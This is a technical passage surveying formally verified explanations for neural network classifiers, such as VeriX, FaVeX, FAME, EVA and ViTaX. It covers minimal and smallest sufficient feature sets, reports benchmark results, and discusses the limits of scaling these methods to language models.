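Attribution scores can help choose the order, since it makes sense to free the least important features first. Sorting the example's features by the size of their LRP-0 relevance gives x₂, x₃, x₁, and freeing them in that order leads to the smaller set at 0.55. The z⁺ heatmap gives x₃, x₂, x₁, which leads to the same set.

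The verifier checks every step, so a misleading heatmap can make the set larger but not wrong. The heatmap therefore doesn't need its own guarantee for this purpose.

VeriX, by Wu and colleagues, orders the pixels using a form of occlusion, starting with those that matter least. It sets each pixel to zero in turn for traffic signs, but inverts each pixel for handwritten digits because their background is already zero. The verifier is Marabou, with a limit of 300 seconds per question.

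VeriX produced the following average results on small networks for the two tasks, with pixels allowed to vary by 5 percent in the digits and 0.5 percent in the traffic signs.

| Search | Digits: pixels kept | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels kept | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive first | 181 of 784 | 175 | 357 of 1,024 | 854 |
| Random order | 294 | 157 | 384 | 814 |
| Least sensitive first, incomplete verifier | 331 | 106 | 385 | 858 |

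For the digits, a good order reduced the average set size by more than a third, while a faster but incomplete verifier nearly doubled it. The differences for traffic signs were small, probably because the range was so narrow that the incomplete verifier could settle most questions.

Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors, which uses sampling to look for image segments that are almost always enough to fix the prediction. It took only 13 seconds per digit. But when they pasted the segments onto 1,000 other pictures, the prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. This shows that segments chosen as almost always enough can often fail, although the test is harsher than the one VeriX passes by construction, since a different background can change pixels by far more than 5 percent.

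The method also works for networks that output a quantity. In one experiment, a network estimated an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, and the verifier checked that the estimate stayed within a chosen tolerance. The explanations included the centre line, a more distant line and an empty area at the bottom of the picture. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to check whether the centre line is in that area.

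### When the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, the verifier may fail to reach a decision. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports that researchers have computed truly minimal sets only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. On image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per question, the standard approach found no counterexamples, even after several hours per image. It kept every pixel in the explanation because the verifier had failed to reach a decision, and the explanations covered much of the image.

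FaVeX, the program introduced in that paper, puts such features in a separate group of unknowns and lets them vary in all later questions. More features can then change at once, so counterexamples are easier to find. In the paper's example, a small tumour classifier with nine features, the standard approach kept features 6, 7 and 9 but had a counterexample only for feature 6. FaVeX found counterexamples for features 6, 8 and 9 and left feature 7 unknown.

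For a handwritten digit, the pixels with counterexamples covered a small area and pointed to a recognisable change into another digit. This makes them easier to interpret than the full set, but they have no guarantee by themselves because the proof also requires the unknown features to stay fixed.

FaVeX saves time by testing many features together and halving the batch whenever the proof fails. Once a single feature fails, it tests the rest one at a time, since large batches rarely succeed after that. It also reuses the case distinctions from earlier proofs.

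Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, object that choosing a good search order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method avoids a fixed order by freeing many features at once. It can't just test each feature alone and free all that pass. In the example, with an allowed distance of 0.8, x₂ and x₃ each pass alone, but freeing both allows a score of −0.2.

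FAME instead adds up how much each feature in a batch can lower the score and compares the total with a limit. At a distance of 0.8, x₁, x₂ and x₃ can lower the example's score by 4, 0.8 and 2.4 respectively. The score is 3, so the batch can include x₂ or x₃ but not both. In a real network, these amounts come from straight-line bounds like those in the previous section, which can be added safely. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own limit, and finding the best batch becomes a hard packing problem. A simple rule that always picks the remaining feature that can lower the score least came within nine features of the best batch on average, and was about ten times faster.

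The bounds are loose if every feature can vary, so FAME first assumes that only a few can vary at once. After freeing a batch of features, it recomputes the bounds and tries to free more. The table compares FAME with VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX.

| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
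| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and produced smaller sets on three of them, even though only VeriX+ guarantees minimal sets. When Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ on FAME's results to make them minimal, the sets for the convolutional digit network shrank to 114 pixels, while the others hardly changed. The networks are all very small, and the fully connected ones have 20 ReLUs each.

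The paper also tests FAME on ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, whereas repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes per picture. The complete procedure adds steps that can only free more pixels, yet the paper reports an average of 241 for it, so the two averages probably cover different sets of pictures. By either average, more than half of the picture stays in the explanation, even though each colour value could vary by only 2/255.

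### Other uses of verified bounds

Some explanation methods use a verifier without looking for a sufficient set. *Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of these, an attribution method called EVA. EVA first calculates how far a rival class could overtake the predicted one if every pixel varied within the range. It then repeats the calculation with one region of the picture fixed. The region's importance is the difference between the two results.

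In the three-feature network, with a range from 0 to 4, the score can fall to −8. Fixing x₁, x₂ or x₃ at 1 raises this minimum to −5, −5 or −2 respectively, so the features have importances of 3, 3 and 6. If interval arithmetic supplies the bounds, the minimum appears to be −7 with x₁ fixed and −5 with x₃ fixed, which changes the importances to 1, 3 and 3. Each bound is sound, but the difference between two sound bounds may be far from the true difference. Neither set of importances singles out the sufficient set {x₁, x₃}.

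EVA therefore guarantees that each bound accounts for every input in the range, including those that sampling would miss. This guarantee doesn't extend to the ranking of the pixels. Tighter bounds did improve EVA's score in a removal test by Fel and colleagues on handwritten digits, where lower is better. It scored 0.148 with interval bounds and 0.089 with the best available bounds. The best of the other methods scored 0.185, but the test did not include LRP.

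EVA is also fast, producing 500 explanations for the digits in 1.3 seconds. Computing verified bounds for the whole of VGG-16 required too much computation, so Fel and colleagues estimated the range of a late layer's activations by sampling and used verified bounds only from there to the output. This version has no guarantee, because the samples may miss extreme values.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user name the wrong class to rule out, because some mistakes are more dangerous than others. For example, misreading a stop sign as a speed limit is more dangerous than misreading it as "no passing". Their program, ViTaX, ranks pixels by the gradient of the named class's score, then finds the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can vary together without that class overtaking the correct one. Adding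 a pixel can only make the proof harder, so a binary search finds where the list ends in about ten calls to the verifier for an image of a digit.

The pixels ViTaX marks have the opposite meaning to those in a sufficient set. In the example, with an allowed distance of 0.55, both methods can mark x₁ alone. As a sufficient set, {x₁} means the answer stays "yes" if x₁ is fixed and the others vary, whereas in ViTaX it means the answer stays "yes" if x₁ varies and the others are fixed.

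This makes one of the paper's comparisons misleading. ViTaX marked 121 pixels per digit and took 12 seconds, while VeriX marked 472 and took 700 seconds. Wang and colleagues count the smaller number of pixels as an advantage. Fewer pixels mean a stronger guarantee for a sufficient set, but for ViTaX they mean that the proof allows less to change. If the set is empty, changing the top-ranked pixel alone could be enough to cause the mistake. ViTaX is still useful for the question it was designed to answer, and it is fast largely because it makes so few queries to the verifier.

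### Finding the smallest set

A smallest sufficient set would avoid the dependence on search order, but finding one is much harder than finding a minimal set. With n features there are 2ⁿ candidate sets, and each may need its own proof. For general networks, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. It involves deciding whether there is a set that works for every allowed input, and checking even one candidate is hard. Under standard assumptions, every method needs exponentially many verifier queries in the worst case.

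One response is to use networks with a simpler structure. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* shows that this makes it relatively easy to find a smallest set of features to hold fixed. The verifier calculates how much each feature could lower the score by itself. The method then frees features, starting with the one that could lower the score least, until freeing the next one could change the answer. No other choice frees more features, because swapping a freed feature for a later one would not reduce the total possible drop in the score.

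On a breast cancer dataset, the new method kept an average of 4 features and took 36 seconds. The deletion algorithm, using a sensitivity order, kept 16 and took 637 seconds. On HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, the new method kept 5.6 features, compared with 9.5 for the deletion algorithm, but was somewhat slower.

The same paper shows why the verifier is worth the extra computing time. When the researchers replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced test values, explanations took 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31 percent of the resulting sets were sufficient on one credit dataset and 25 percent on HELOC. The samples missed narrow peaks and dips in the feature networks.

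Additive models can't represent interactions between features, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) adds terms that combine several features. It proves that finding a smallest set is then as hard as for general networks, even if each term combines only a small, fixed number of features.

They offer two ways around this. The first is a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which a free feature may take different values in different terms. Suppose two terms share x₂ and contribute −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, but 3 and −2 when x₂ is 1. The total is always 1, so x₂ can be left free under the ordinary definition. Under the stricter one, both terms may contribute −2, for a total of −4, so x₂ must stay fixed. Any set that passes the stricter test is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may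 be larger than necessary. These sets were smaller on average than those from both versions of the deletion algorithm on only four of nine tabular datasets.

The second way requires the features to form small groups that don't interact with each other. The method can then treat each group as a single term and find a set of the smallest possible size. It produced smaller sets on all nine datasets. On HELOC, it kept 21 percent of the features and took about 12 minutes, while the deletion algorithm kept at least 55 percent and took about 50 minutes. Both solutions help people who can choose the model's architecture in advance, but not people who have to explain an existing image classifier.

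### Scattered pixels and unlikely pictures

Even a minimal set may be hard to read. The digit explanations from VeriX keep almost a quarter of the pixels, many scattered over the black background. Wu and colleagues reply that the network does depend on these pixels, because to recognise a 2 it has to rule out a 0 and a 3, which would have ink where the 2 has none. The zᴮ heatmaps for digits showed something similar. For a convolutional network trained on traffic signs, the sets mostly left out the area around the sign, so the scatter is not simply a product of the algorithm.

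This is a good answer to the objection that the background pixels are errors, but it doesn't make 181 unranked pixels easier to understand. The counterexamples can help, because VeriX stores one for every pixel it keeps, and each shows which other class the network would choose. In a picture of a 1, for example, Wu and colleagues could mark which pixels ruled out an 8, a 5 or a 2.

The counterexamples may be unrealistic. The verifier can change every free pixel independently, and most of the resulting pictures would look like noise. If one of them changes the prediction, the algorithm keeps a pixel that might never matter for real photographs. In the three-feature example, suppose x₃ never exceeds 1.5 in practice. Then x₁ alone would be sufficient, and x₃ would be in the explanation only because of inputs that never occur.

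Wu and colleagues suggest choosing the range so that counterexamples stay close to real data. A narrower range excludes more of the noise, but it also excludes many realistic changes, such as a shadow across a traffic sign. A proof about every input in the range still holds for the realistic ones, so including unrealistic inputs can only make the set larger than it needs to be. Realistic inputs outside the range are a more serious problem, because the proof doesn't cover them.

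### The distance to language models

The total running time depends on the number of verifier queries as well as the time each one takes. The deletion algorithm needs one query per feature, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels would take about 14 hours even at one second per query. Processing features in batches reduces this time, but a query on a large network often takes much longer than a second.

None of these methods has produced a sufficient set for a large language model. Even on the small vision transformers in the previous section, the best verifier left many questions unsettled. With text, somebody also has to decide which replacements to allow, because a word can't change by 5 percent. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work that let each word change into one of its closest neighbours, which gives a finite list of alternatives. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that their bounds can't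 represent such a list exactly if it has gaps, because the bounds always cover the whole interval between the lowest and highest values.
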